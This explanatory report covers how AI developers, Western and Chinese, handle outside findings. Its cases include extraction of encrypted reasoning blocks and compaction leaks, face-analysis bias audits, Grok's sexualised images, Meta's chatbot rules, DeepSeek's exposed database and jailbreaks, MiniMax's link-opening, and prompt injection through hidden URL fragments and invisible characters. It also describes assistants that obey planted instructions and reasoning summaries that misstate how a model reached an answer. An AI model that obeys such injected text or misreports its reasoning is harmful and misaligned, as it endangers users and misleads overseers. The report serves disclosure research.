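The researchers told all three companies before publishing on 10 August. Each acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. In a post for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues explain that the companies largely fixed the flaw by checking blocks more strictly, for example by tying each one to its conversation and the model that wrote it. They don't break the changes down by company, quote a statement from Anthropic or Google, or say how long either took to respond.

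In the July tests, Anthropic's other models couldn't read blocks from Fable 5, but Haiku could read blocks from Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore already had a way to prevent at least this kind of transfer but hadn't applied it to all its models.

The weakness in both Green's report and the later one was that blocks worked outside the conversation they came from. The later report differed mainly in showing what an attacker could do with it. A low priority was defensible on Green's evidence alone, but his main recommendation, to stop blocks from working in other conversations, would probably have prevented the July attack. The case is a good argument for addressing an easily fixed weakness before anyone has shown that it does harm, although tying blocks to conversations can interfere with switching models or shortening a long session.

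Stricter checks address the root cause of attackers moving blocks between conversations, but they don't do the same for the extraction of reasoning. Whichever model continues the conversation has to read its earlier reasoning, so an attacker can still try to get that model to reveal it, which is why Panfilov and colleagues call such reasoning "semi-hidden". Stricter checks also can't make passwords secret again once someone has decoded them, so the researchers advise users to treat anything sensitive in a shared block as exposed.

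### The feature OpenAI missed

Xint, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, found in August that OpenAI's new checks did not cover a feature called compaction. When a conversation gets too long, compaction uses a model to compress it into an encrypted item. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's checks stopped other models from reading reasoning blocks directly, but the model that had written the reasoning could still put it into a compacted item.

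Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol produce some reasoning and compact it, then gave the compacted output to the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and asked them to repeat their input word for word. Both models returned Sol's reasoning. As in the July attack, an older or weaker model revealed reasoning that the stronger one would have kept hidden. The attacks differed only in what contained the reasoning, which here was the compacted output.

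OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint published its findings three days later. Xint had discovered the flaw in August, at least 53 days before the fix, but the date it reported the flaw to OpenAI isn't given. OpenAI hasn't described the fix publicly. If the fix tied compacted items to the model that made them, variants of the attack should fail too, whereas a filter for requests to repeat the input would be easier to avoid.

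These details come from Xint, whose post included no statement from OpenAI. Xint argued that a competitor could have used the method for large-scale distillation, but it didn't report training a model to test this. On 8 October, Xint had also described a billing error in compaction that made OpenAI's models nearly free to use.

Even if OpenAI closes every such gap, competitors can still imitate the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, investigated whether hiding the reasoning prevents theft. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the three researchers collected answers and reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained a second model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from them. A small model scored 68.4% on a set of maths problems when trained only on the answers, and 76.0% when its training included the reconstructed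 reasoning. The reconstructions were useful even though they weren't GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning. But they couldn't have revealed a password that appeared only in the hidden text, so encryption still protects users more fully than it protects the developer.

### Whom do the limits bind?

OpenAI responded to the repeated-word attack with a technical limit and a reminder of its terms of service. A technical limit applies to every user regardless of intent, but terms of service apply only to people who have agreed to them and work best against those who use their real names and have something to lose.

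Terms of service don't by themselves stop companies from copying models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes requests that arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. If Anthropic closes one account, the others can continue, and it may be hard to sue an organisation abroad whose identity it has to infer. The terms are still useful because they give Anthropic a clear reason to close the accounts it finds.

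Academics who publish have to describe their experiments under their own names, which makes a breach easy to prove. A warning like ChatGPT's may therefore discourage the people most likely to report a flaw more than those who want to exploit it. Dropbox could only discover that OpenAI's filter didn't work by sending the kind of prompt it was meant to block. OpenAI treated this as helpful, but a student without a large company's legal department might not have counted on that response.

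Identity checks fall between the two kinds of limit. While Green was testing the encrypted blocks, OpenAI's coding assistant required him to upload pictures of his driving licence before he could continue. Later, when he tried to extract the companies' hidden instructions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants refused to help, even though he had passed the check. He switched to Kimi 2.6, a model from another company, which helped him. The refusals delayed a researcher who had identified himself, and an anonymous attacker could have made the same switch.

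A contract can make exceptions for particular people, which a technical limit can't do on its own. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from its customers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. Such access helps a few chosen evaluators and gives the developer a say in what they publish.

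Other researchers could no longer read the reasoning once the July attack stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues had used the attack to check the summaries of reasoning that companies show users. In one case, the summary described Opus 4.8 working through a maths problem step by step, but the decoded reasoning showed that the model began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer. The summary alone would have misled users about how the model reached its answer.

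The researchers suggest that developers consider leaving the reasoning of older models unencrypted. Many more people could then check what these models do with private information. Competitors could also copy the reasoning, but they would presumably gain less from it than from the newest model's.

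## How do developers respond to findings of bias or harm to users?

People often find bias or harmful content in an AI product through ordinary use rather than by attacking it. Their findings usually reach the developer through a newspaper, an academic paper or a campaign. The developer may respond by changing the model, limiting who can use it or rewriting its rules.

### Why these findings bypass security teams

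A security team wants to know what an attacker did and which safeguard failed. A finding that face-analysis software mistakes a woman for a man may involve neither, so it doesn't fit the usual report form. Piao and colleagues found that few vendors accept reports of harmful content. They recommend a way to report safety problems that is separate from vendors' vulnerability programmes, and monitoring of how people use the product.

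The person harmed may not be a user. If a stranger asks a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, she can't use the feedback button because she isn't part of the conversation.

Journalists, academics and campaigners publish findings as part of their work, and they have less reason than security researchers to wait for a fix. Publishing a system's error rate for darker-skinned women doesn't help attackers the way publishing a working exploit does. One exception is news of a tool that makes fake nude images of people, which may also advertise the tool.

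Some researchers have borrowed practices from software security. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against bias in AI, has published a report on applying the lessons of bug bounties to algorithmic harms. Buolamwini had already used a form of coordinated disclosure in her best-known audit.

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini took up the subject after face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft and IBM, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. Other companies could send these products a photograph and get back a guess at whether the face was male or female.

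Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from photographs of members of parliament. A dermatologist classified the faces on a scale of skin types. Women made up 44.6% of the set, and people with darker skin made up 46.4%. Older test sets were less balanced. In one, only 5.4% of the faces had darker skin, so software could have got all of them wrong and still scored 94.6%.

In May 2017, all three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. Buolamwini (2019) told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that the rate reached 47% for women with some of the darker skin types, compared with 50% for random guessing.

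On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies their paper with the company names removed. The names became public on 9 February 2018, when the New York Times reported the findings. All three companies then released new versions, IBM 66 days after being sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and also tested Amazon's Rekognition and a product from a smaller company, Kairos. The first audit had named neither company.

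| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between groups, May 2017 | Gap between groups, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

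The gap is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest. In August 2018, every product did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps equal their error rates for darker-skinned women. IBM's product still got 17% of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with about 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

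Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, whose error rate fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. The rate for lighter-skinned men barely changed because it was already close to zero.

These figures may understate the problem because the researchers left out any photograph in which the software found no face. This kind of failure, which prompted Buolamwini's work, was therefore not counted as an error.

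### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

The three named companies had improved by August 2018, while the two others performed about as badly as the named companies had a year earlier. This fits the idea that public naming leads companies to improve. More direct evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so they were probably responding to it at least in part.

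But Amazon and Kairos weren't a proper control group, because nobody had tested them in 2017. Either might have started out worse and improved just as quickly as the companies in the first audit. The researchers also chose them for particular reasons, Amazon because police used its product and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos's founder took the findings seriously, yet its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

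The comparison also can't separate the effect of public naming from that of the private warning before it. IBM had new results ready in time for Buolamwini to present them with the original study, so it had probably started work before the newspaper named it. It may have wanted to fix the flaw or expected bad publicity. Competition may also have mattered, since none of the three companies would have wanted to be the only one that hadn't improved. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test many companies, randomly choose which to warn privately and which to name publicly, and then test them all again.

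Another possibility is that the companies improved mainly on this test. The researchers hadn't given them the photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM assembled one and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate the researchers found.

IBM got the lower figure by counting only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Suppose software classifies 100 women and gets 17 wrong, but it is very confident about only 60 of them and gets two of those wrong. Counting only those 60 lowers the error rate from 17% to 3.3%. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see 17 mistakes.

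Later tests with other faces were less encouraging. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found that, on photographs of people from the Global South, accuracy differed between men and women by up to 10% for Microsoft and by 38.5% for Megvii's Face++. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2018 gaps, which also took skin type into account, but they suggest that Megvii's improvement on the parliamentary photographs didn't extend to everyone.

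IBM and Microsoft attributed their improvements largely to better training data. Collecting such data can harm people too. IBM built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face-recognition systems.

*Actionable Auditing* gives unusually good evidence that companies changed their products, not just their policies. Anyone could pay to use the software, so the researchers could test the old and new versions on the same photographs without the companies' help.

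### Amazon's dispute

Amazon rejected the findings the day after they became public in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, called the paper "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong feature, facial analysis instead of facial recognition. Facial analysis guesses attributes of a face, such as its gender or whether it is smiling. Facial recognition tries to match a face to a particular person, as police use it to do. Amazon builds the two features with different technology and training data. Wood is right that a 31% error rate in guessing gender doesn't mean that police would misidentify 31% of suspects, and the researchers had called the products they tested "facial recognition products".

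But Amazon sold both features, and the audit measured only one. A group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other". Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that they were especially worried about uses such as policing. The US standards institute NIST later tested 189 algorithms and found that some were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistakenly match two different people who were Asian or African American than two who were white. These results make the worry reasonable for the industry as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about Rekognition, which Wood said nobody could download for testing outside Amazon's servers.

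Wood also complained that the paper gave no confidence threshold. Amazon advised police to use only matches with at least 99% confidence. Wood reported that a test at this level had produced no false matches, using photographs from parliamentary websites and a set of one million images. But customers could ignore Amazon's advice. Biometric Update quotes the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, as saying "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." An analyst at the same office defended the product by saying that a person made the final decision.

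Amazon's best point was that the audit had used an old version. The researchers ran their test in August 2018, and in November Amazon released what Wood called significant improvements. Amazon then tested the software on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender.

If Rekognition still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, Amazon should have seen roughly 300 errors among the 1,000 African American women in its test. Either the November version was much better or the test was easier, perhaps because of the photographs or the confidence threshold. Wood's post doesn't include the photographs or the error rate for each group, so outsiders can't tell which.

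Buolamwini emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. If the November update removed the gap, Amazon may have fixed the flaw between that email and the paper's publication, then disputed the report anyway. But Wood doesn't say that the email or the audit led to the update.

In June 2020, during protests over racism in the United States, Amazon said it would pause police use of its face recognition for at least a year. IBM left the market, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until there was a federal law. By limiting access, these decisions addressed an objection that better accuracy couldn't. Buolamwini had told Congress that authoritarian governments and others could abuse face-based tools however accurate they were.

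### Grok's images of real people

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X launched a feature that let users edit pictures with xAI's Grok. Users posted requests for Grok to remove the clothing from photographs of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Musk joined in at first, reposting generated images of himself and others in bikinis.

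Grok posted the images on X, so outsiders could count them without xAI's cooperation. The New York Times (2026) used data from an analytics company and found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts about the feature. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised pictures of women.

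The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. The same share of all 4.6 million images from that period would be about three million. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children as well as women.

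Neither figure is a count of real people whom Grok undressed without their consent. CCDH's definition of sexualized images included swimwear, and it used an AI tool to classify the images. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs from pictures generated from text alone. But even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman, Grok would have made 180,000 such images in nine days.

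CCDH also estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 such images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes by the AI tool could put it outside that range.

X first restricted Grok's image feature on 8 or 9 January, when it limited the feature to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, according to the Times. Paying users could still use Grok to undress strangers in images, and Engadget complained that X had "merely turned it into a premium feature".

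On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. This restriction targeted the harm itself, but the Times describes it as a limit on requests to Grok's X account, and Grok also has its own app and website. X may have enforced the limit by filtering requests or finished images, which would leave the model just as capable of making the pictures.

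When CCDH checked the 101 images of children again on 15 January, 29 were still online, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. That was more than two weeks after the feature launched and a day after the second restriction. The check shows that X had been slow to remove old images, but not whether Grok would still make new ones.

To test that, researchers could ask volunteers for photographs and consent, then send the same requests through X, the app and the website for several weeks. They would also need to vary the wording, because a filter may detect the word "bikini" but miss a description of one. Researchers generally can't run this test for sexualised images of children, because making the images would be a crime in many countries. The public therefore has to rely largely on xAI and the authorities for information about the most serious part of the harm.

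### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In an August 2025 report republished by Global News, Reuters said that an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also let them give users untrue medical information and help make the case that white people are more intelligent than Black people. The rules covered Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

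eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* explains that the document ran to 200 pages and that staff who built and trained the chatbots used it. It defined which answers were acceptable, which didn't necessarily mean that they were ideal. There were limits, too. According to Wccftech, romantic conversations with children were acceptable only if they didn't become sexually suggestive, although a chatbot could tell a child that "your youthful form is a work of art".

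Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the guidelines were authentic and responded to the passages about children after Reuters raised concerns. In a letter to Meta, US senator Edward Markey notes that the company called the passage an error but didn't revise the rules until Reuters exposed them.

The passage is harder to explain as an error than one bad line in 200 pages would be, because the document had a whole section on users who describe themselves as children, with sample answers. Markey also cites Reuters' finding that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The reviewers may have read it carelessly, but the passage had passed the process meant to catch such errors.

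Meta had been more combative after an earlier Wall Street Journal investigation of its chatbots. According to Wccftech, Meta accused the newspaper of "manipulating" its products, while promising extra measures to prevent such use. A company can reasonably object that a determined tester will get answers that few ordinary users would see. The document weakened that defence for romantic conversations with children, because it showed that Meta's own rules allowed some of them without manipulation.

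Withdrawing the passage changed Meta's rules, but editing a document doesn't by itself change how a chatbot behaves. For children to notice a difference, Meta's staff would have to retrain the model, give it new instructions or add a filter. Meta could also have blocked children from using the chatbots, but that would depend on knowing users' ages, and some children lie about theirs.

The public learned about Meta's old rules only because Reuters had seen them, and it can't read the new ones unless Meta publishes them or somebody leaks them. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded that Meta preserve its records and give documents to Congress. Those records could show who approved the passage and when Meta withdrew it, but not how the chatbots behaved afterwards.

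To find that out, adult testers could set up accounts with a stated age of 13 and send each chatbot the same several hundred messages, most of them ordinary things a child might say. They would keep the messages private, as Raji and Buolamwini did with their photographs, and repeat the test after each change Meta announced. Publishing the messages at the end would let readers judge whether anyone had manipulated the chatbot.

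## How do Chinese AI developers respond to outside reports?

Megvii, the only Chinese company in the *Gender Shades* audit, took 190 days to release an improved product, one day longer than Microsoft. Such direct comparisons between Chinese and Western developers are rare. The fullest recent accounts concern DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models have customers worldwide. DeepSeek closed an exposed database soon after outsiders reported it but didn't reply to them. MiniMax publicly explained why it had opened private links in its customers' messages but left out some of what the researchers had found.

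### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the company famous, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked the security of DeepSeek's systems. Within minutes, they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. CyberScoop reports that it exposed more than a million lines of internal data, including users' chat histories, API secrets and logs going back to 6 January. HotHardware's *DeepSeek AI Stumbles As Sensitive User Data Is Exposed To The Web* adds that none of DeepSeek's web pages linked to the database, so an ordinary visitor wouldn't have found it, but someone checking the company's servers easily could.

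According to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*, Wiz's staff weren't sure how to report a flaw to a new company based in China, so they wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. DeepSeek locked the database within 30 minutes of the mass email. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters it took less than an hour, and CyberScoop reported "within hours". These figures are consistent, but all three probably come from Wiz. Futurism, citing Wired, reports that nobody at DeepSeek ever replied.

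DeepSeek could act quickly because this was an ordinary security flaw. An engineer only had to require a password or block outside connections, and rewording a prompt would not bypass either fix.

Closing the database couldn't recover any data somebody had already copied. Luttwak believed others had found the database because it was so easy to find, although Engadget reports no evidence that anyone had. Wiz had looked at as little as possible to protect users' privacy, so it couldn't tell how far an intruder might have got into DeepSeek's other systems. DeepSeek's records might have settled both questions, but Wiz published its findings on 29 January without an answer from the company.

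### Jailbreaks of models that anyone can download

Other researchers tested R1 itself. According to Brodsky's *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue*, a joint team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania found weaknesses in R1's safety mechanisms. DeepSeek couldn't deal with this finding the way it dealt with the database, because R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters and anyone can download and run it.

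If someone reports a jailbreak of R1, DeepSeek can add a safety classifier to its own app and train its next model to refuse more often. Neither change affects the copies of R1 that people already have. Someone who downloads the next model can also remove its safeguards, which Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes as trivial.

Developers outside China face this problem too. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely.

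Outside reports about open-weight models are still useful because companies that run a model for their own customers can add filters, and others can choose a different model. The findings are also easier to check, since a downloaded model stays the same and the developer can't close the tester's account. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change the model or its filters at any time, so a second tester may not be testing the same system. Testers do have to say whether a jailbreak worked on the downloaded model or on DeepSeek's own app, which may have extra filters.

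Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so its developer has more reason than most to test it first. In December 2025, Shakeel Hashim complained in Transformer that the documentation for DeepSeek's new V3.2 model didn't mention any safety testing before release. He accepted that DeepSeek might have done the tests without publishing them, and thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But DeepSeek had missed an obvious opportunity to say whether its newer models resisted attacks better than R1 did.

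Outsiders could find out by downloading both models and giving them the same harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. They would also need to run the test on DeepSeek's app, since DeepSeek may have improved its filters without changing the model.

### How HD Moore traced private prompts

Privacy problems are harder for outsiders to detect, because customers can't see what happens to a prompt after they send it. To check, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials, such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* explains that no legitimate system would use them, so any use meant that a person or their software had seen the prompt.

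A prompt often passes through several companies. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how OpenRouter forwards a customer's request to one of many companies that run AI models, and how that company may forward it again. To find out where a leak occurred, Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, he also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets someone later used.

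Moore found signs that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models. The attackers stole a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's cloud. They looked for stored files and passwords, and tried to add their own users to keep their access.

He also found that a Chinese AI developer opened web addresses from more than half of the prompts he sent to its models between July and October. Some of the prompts were sent with an instruction not to collect data, or with a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to mean that nobody stores the prompt after answering it. The developer opened addresses from about two-thirds of these, so the privacy settings did not appear to protect them.

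Dragos didn't name the developer when it published the study on 19 November. Moore later told Reuters that it was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. An internet connection in Singapore had repeatedly opened the addresses two to three days after he sent the prompts. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently, which is good evidence that the cause was MiniMax's service and not the model.

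Some coverage blames MiniMax for more than this. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, says MiniMax was the harmful provider in two of three cases where someone misused a decoy. The fuller accounts treat the opened addresses separately from the break-ins at the three companies and don't connect MiniMax with the stolen Amazon keys.

### What MiniMax explained and what it left out

MiniMax confirmed the main finding. It said its security system had collected and stored web links from messages that arrived through other companies, and had automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. It also said it hadn't kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the activity.

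This is a plausible explanation for the visits from Singapore. Email services also open links automatically to look for malicious pages. The delay of two or three days is a little odd, since a scan that late can't protect anyone from the answer to that prompt. But it could still help MiniMax identify customers who were misusing its service.

The assurance about full conversations is less comforting than it sounds, because many file-sharing services show a document to anyone who has the link. If a customer pasted such a link into a prompt, MiniMax could have opened the document without storing the rest of the conversation.

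MiniMax added that it had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that anyone had disclosed customers' conversations or its models' answers to third parties. This finding is hard to assess without knowing how many requests it examined. If MiniMax really kept no full conversations, it also had fewer records to check for a leak.

MiniMax's statement didn't address two of Moore's other findings. One of his secret links appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging platform, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. This could have an innocent explanation, such as a security analyst asking colleagues about a suspicious address, but even then, people would have been reading part of a prompt, which customers wouldn't expect from an automatic scan.

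The other finding was that somebody had tried to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. The attempts began after links appeared to stop being opened on 22 October. Moore couldn't tell whether the attempts obtained any code or who made them, so MiniMax may not have been responsible. The company could still have said whether its security system ever followed links to code and whether it had looked into the attempts.

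Public accounts don't make clear when Dragos first contacted MiniMax, or whether it did so before publishing. The opening of links seems to have stopped four weeks before the study came out, which could mean MiniMax responded to a private warning. But MiniMax could equally have noticed the unusual links itself or changed its system for another reason.

MiniMax's terms may also have allowed more than its customers realised. In March 2026, *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) quoted a clause under which using or disclosing confidential information to improve algorithms or services does not breach confidentiality. MiniMax could perhaps argue that security scanning improves its service. A customer who had chosen zero data retention on another company's website would probably never have read that clause. Moore warns that "a privacy flag only binds the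 first hop", meaning the first company to receive the prompt.

### When another company runs the model

Several of the leaks that companies disclosed after Moore's study involved Chinese models but no failure by the Chinese developers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* gives the explanations of three companies that run other developers' models:

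- **Together AI** said that an AI coding agent had exposed one of its credentials on GitHub. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July, which customers had sent to models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot.
- **Phala** said that an attacker had broken into a server running a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and might have had access until 8 November.
- **Novita** said that a configuration error had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

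DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot could not have prevented the first two leaks, because they had published their models and didn't control the servers. DeepSeek would therefore have been the wrong company to notify about Phala's leak. In Novita's case, the customer might have thought that MiniMax would never see the prompt.

Atlas Cloud, a US company that offers MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that nobody would process its customers' data in China. It said that MiniMax's explanation matched its own findings, stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax, and told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secrets in their prompts as exposed. That advice is more useful to customers than an assurance that MiniMax has deleted the links, because they can replace a password without knowing who saw it.

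OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Some of these steps were only precautions. It also notified customers who might have been affected and is adapting Moore's method for its own tests. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, a Chinese news report that cites BleepingComputer, names the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but OpenRouter itself had not named them by 1 December.

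### Why might a developer not reply?

A developer may not respond because the report never reached the right person. Wiz couldn't find an obvious place to send its report, and many young AI companies don't provide one. Piao and colleagues found that 64% of AI vendors had some way to report a flaw, whereas 72% of the largest US companies (the Fortune 100) had bug bounties. They suggest that many AI vendors are young and put growth before security procedures.

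But this doesn't explain why DeepSeek didn't reply to Wiz's report, because the timing makes it very likely that somebody read one of the messages and acted on it. The lack of a reporting channel probably still made a reply less likely. An engineer who gets an unexpected message from a foreign company may fix the problem and leave the reply to someone else, and a young company may not have decided whose job that is.

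Legal caution could also play a part. China introduced rules in 2021 on reporting vulnerabilities to the state and on publishing them, and a company's lawyers might prefer that staff say nothing to a foreign security firm. This would better explain a refusal to discuss details of an unfixed flaw than a failure to send a short thank-you after closing the database. MiniMax published an explanation, so Chinese companies can evidently say something in public about such findings.

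Chinese developers may also distrust the people who test them. Wiz and Dragos both sell security services, and foreign reports about Chinese AI arrive at a time of political tension. When Moore named MiniMax, the US government was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that a competitor or a politician would use anything it admitted against it. Distrust doesn't seem to have stopped DeepSeek from acting on Wiz's report, but it might be why the company didn't reply.

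Unfamiliarity with coordinated disclosure is a poor explanation in MiniMax's case. On 22 November, three days after Dragos published its study, MiniMax announced that one of its internal models had found flaws in several published encryption schemes. IT之家's *MiniMax 利用最新内部模型破解多个密码学前沿方案，刷新国际挑战赛纪录* reports that MiniMax sent the results to the schemes' authors before publishing them and described this as responsible disclosure. MiniMax therefore understands what finders and developers expect from each other, at least when it is the one reporting the flaws.

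The remaining explanation is indifference, which is hard to prove from the outside. DeepSeek cared enough about the open database to close it, but it may not have cared about telling Wiz or its own users anything further. MiniMax replied to only some of the findings, and it may have been indifferent to the rest or still investigating them.

Western developers have also failed to answer reports, and most of the same explanations could apply to them. Piao and colleagues write that Boucher and colleagues had earlier told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt their commercial language models. Boucher's group received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time.

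The Chinese developer Zhipu had not acknowledged Shen and colleagues' jailbreak report, but neither had OpenAI or Databricks, so its silence seems less specific to China. Chinese disclosure law can't explain the two American companies' silence, and a simpler explanation for all three is that they have a low opinion of jailbreak reports.

Responses can also differ among Western companies that have the same flaw. *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL* (Hurley, 2025) describes an attack that the security company Cato Networks demonstrated on AI assistants in web browsers. Cato put hidden instructions after the "#" in the address of a legitimate website. When the user asked about the page, some assistants read the whole address and followed the instructions. In the demonstrations, Google's Gemini directed the user to a telephone scam, Microsoft's Copilot showed a fake account check,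 and Perplexity's Comet was told to send the user's banking data to an attacker.

Microsoft and Perplexity fixed the flaw, but when Cato published its findings, it said Google's version was still unresolved. Google also didn't respond to Hurley's request for comment. A company can decline to speak to a journalist and still answer a researcher in private, so this doesn't show that Google ignored Cato. Similarly, a Chinese company that doesn't comment in the foreign press may still have answered the researchers who reported a flaw.

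Whether a developer replies is also a poor measure of how well it protects its users. xAI acknowledged the report about Grok, but the leak still worked eleven weeks later. DeepSeek never answered Wiz but closed its database within the hour. DeepSeek's flaw was much easier to fix, so this doesn't show that it is the more responsible company. For a fairer comparison, researchers would need to send the same kind of report to Chinese and Western developers at the same time, in both English and Chinese, and record separately when each company replied and when the flaw could no longer be exploited. If Chinese developers answered the Chinese version more often, language or distrust of foreigners would be a more likely reason than indifference for leaving English reports unanswered.

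## How long do responses and fixes take?

A developer can reply promptly and then take months over the fix, or fix a flaw at once and never reply, as DeepSeek did. A fair comparison of response times therefore needs four intervals, all counted from the day of the report:

- to the first reply from a person, as opposed to an automatic acknowledgement
- to the first mitigation, such as switching off a feature or blocking the reported prompt
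- to the confirmed fix, when the developer has finished the repair and someone has checked that the attack no longer works
- to the public notice, when the developer tells users about the flaw

### One flaw at 12, 34 and 94 days

On 5 July 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger told Amazon Web Services (AWS) that its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, followed instructions written in invisible characters. Together with another flaw, this let an attacker run commands on a programmer's computer. Rehberger describes the exchange in *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. AWS answered his email and sent him to its reporting programme on HackerOne, but that programme didn't cover Amazon's AI products, and adding them took a few more days.

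According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a version released on 17 July asked for the user's approval before running the commands involved. AWS told Rehberger that it had resolved the flaw as of 8 August, and it published a security bulletin on 7 October. The first mitigation therefore took 12 days, the fix 34 and the public notice 94, and AWS could truthfully quote any of these figures. The 34-day figure relies on AWS's own statement that the flaw was resolved. Its bulletin describes only the approval step, although Rehberger had also recommended removing the invisible characters before the model reads them.

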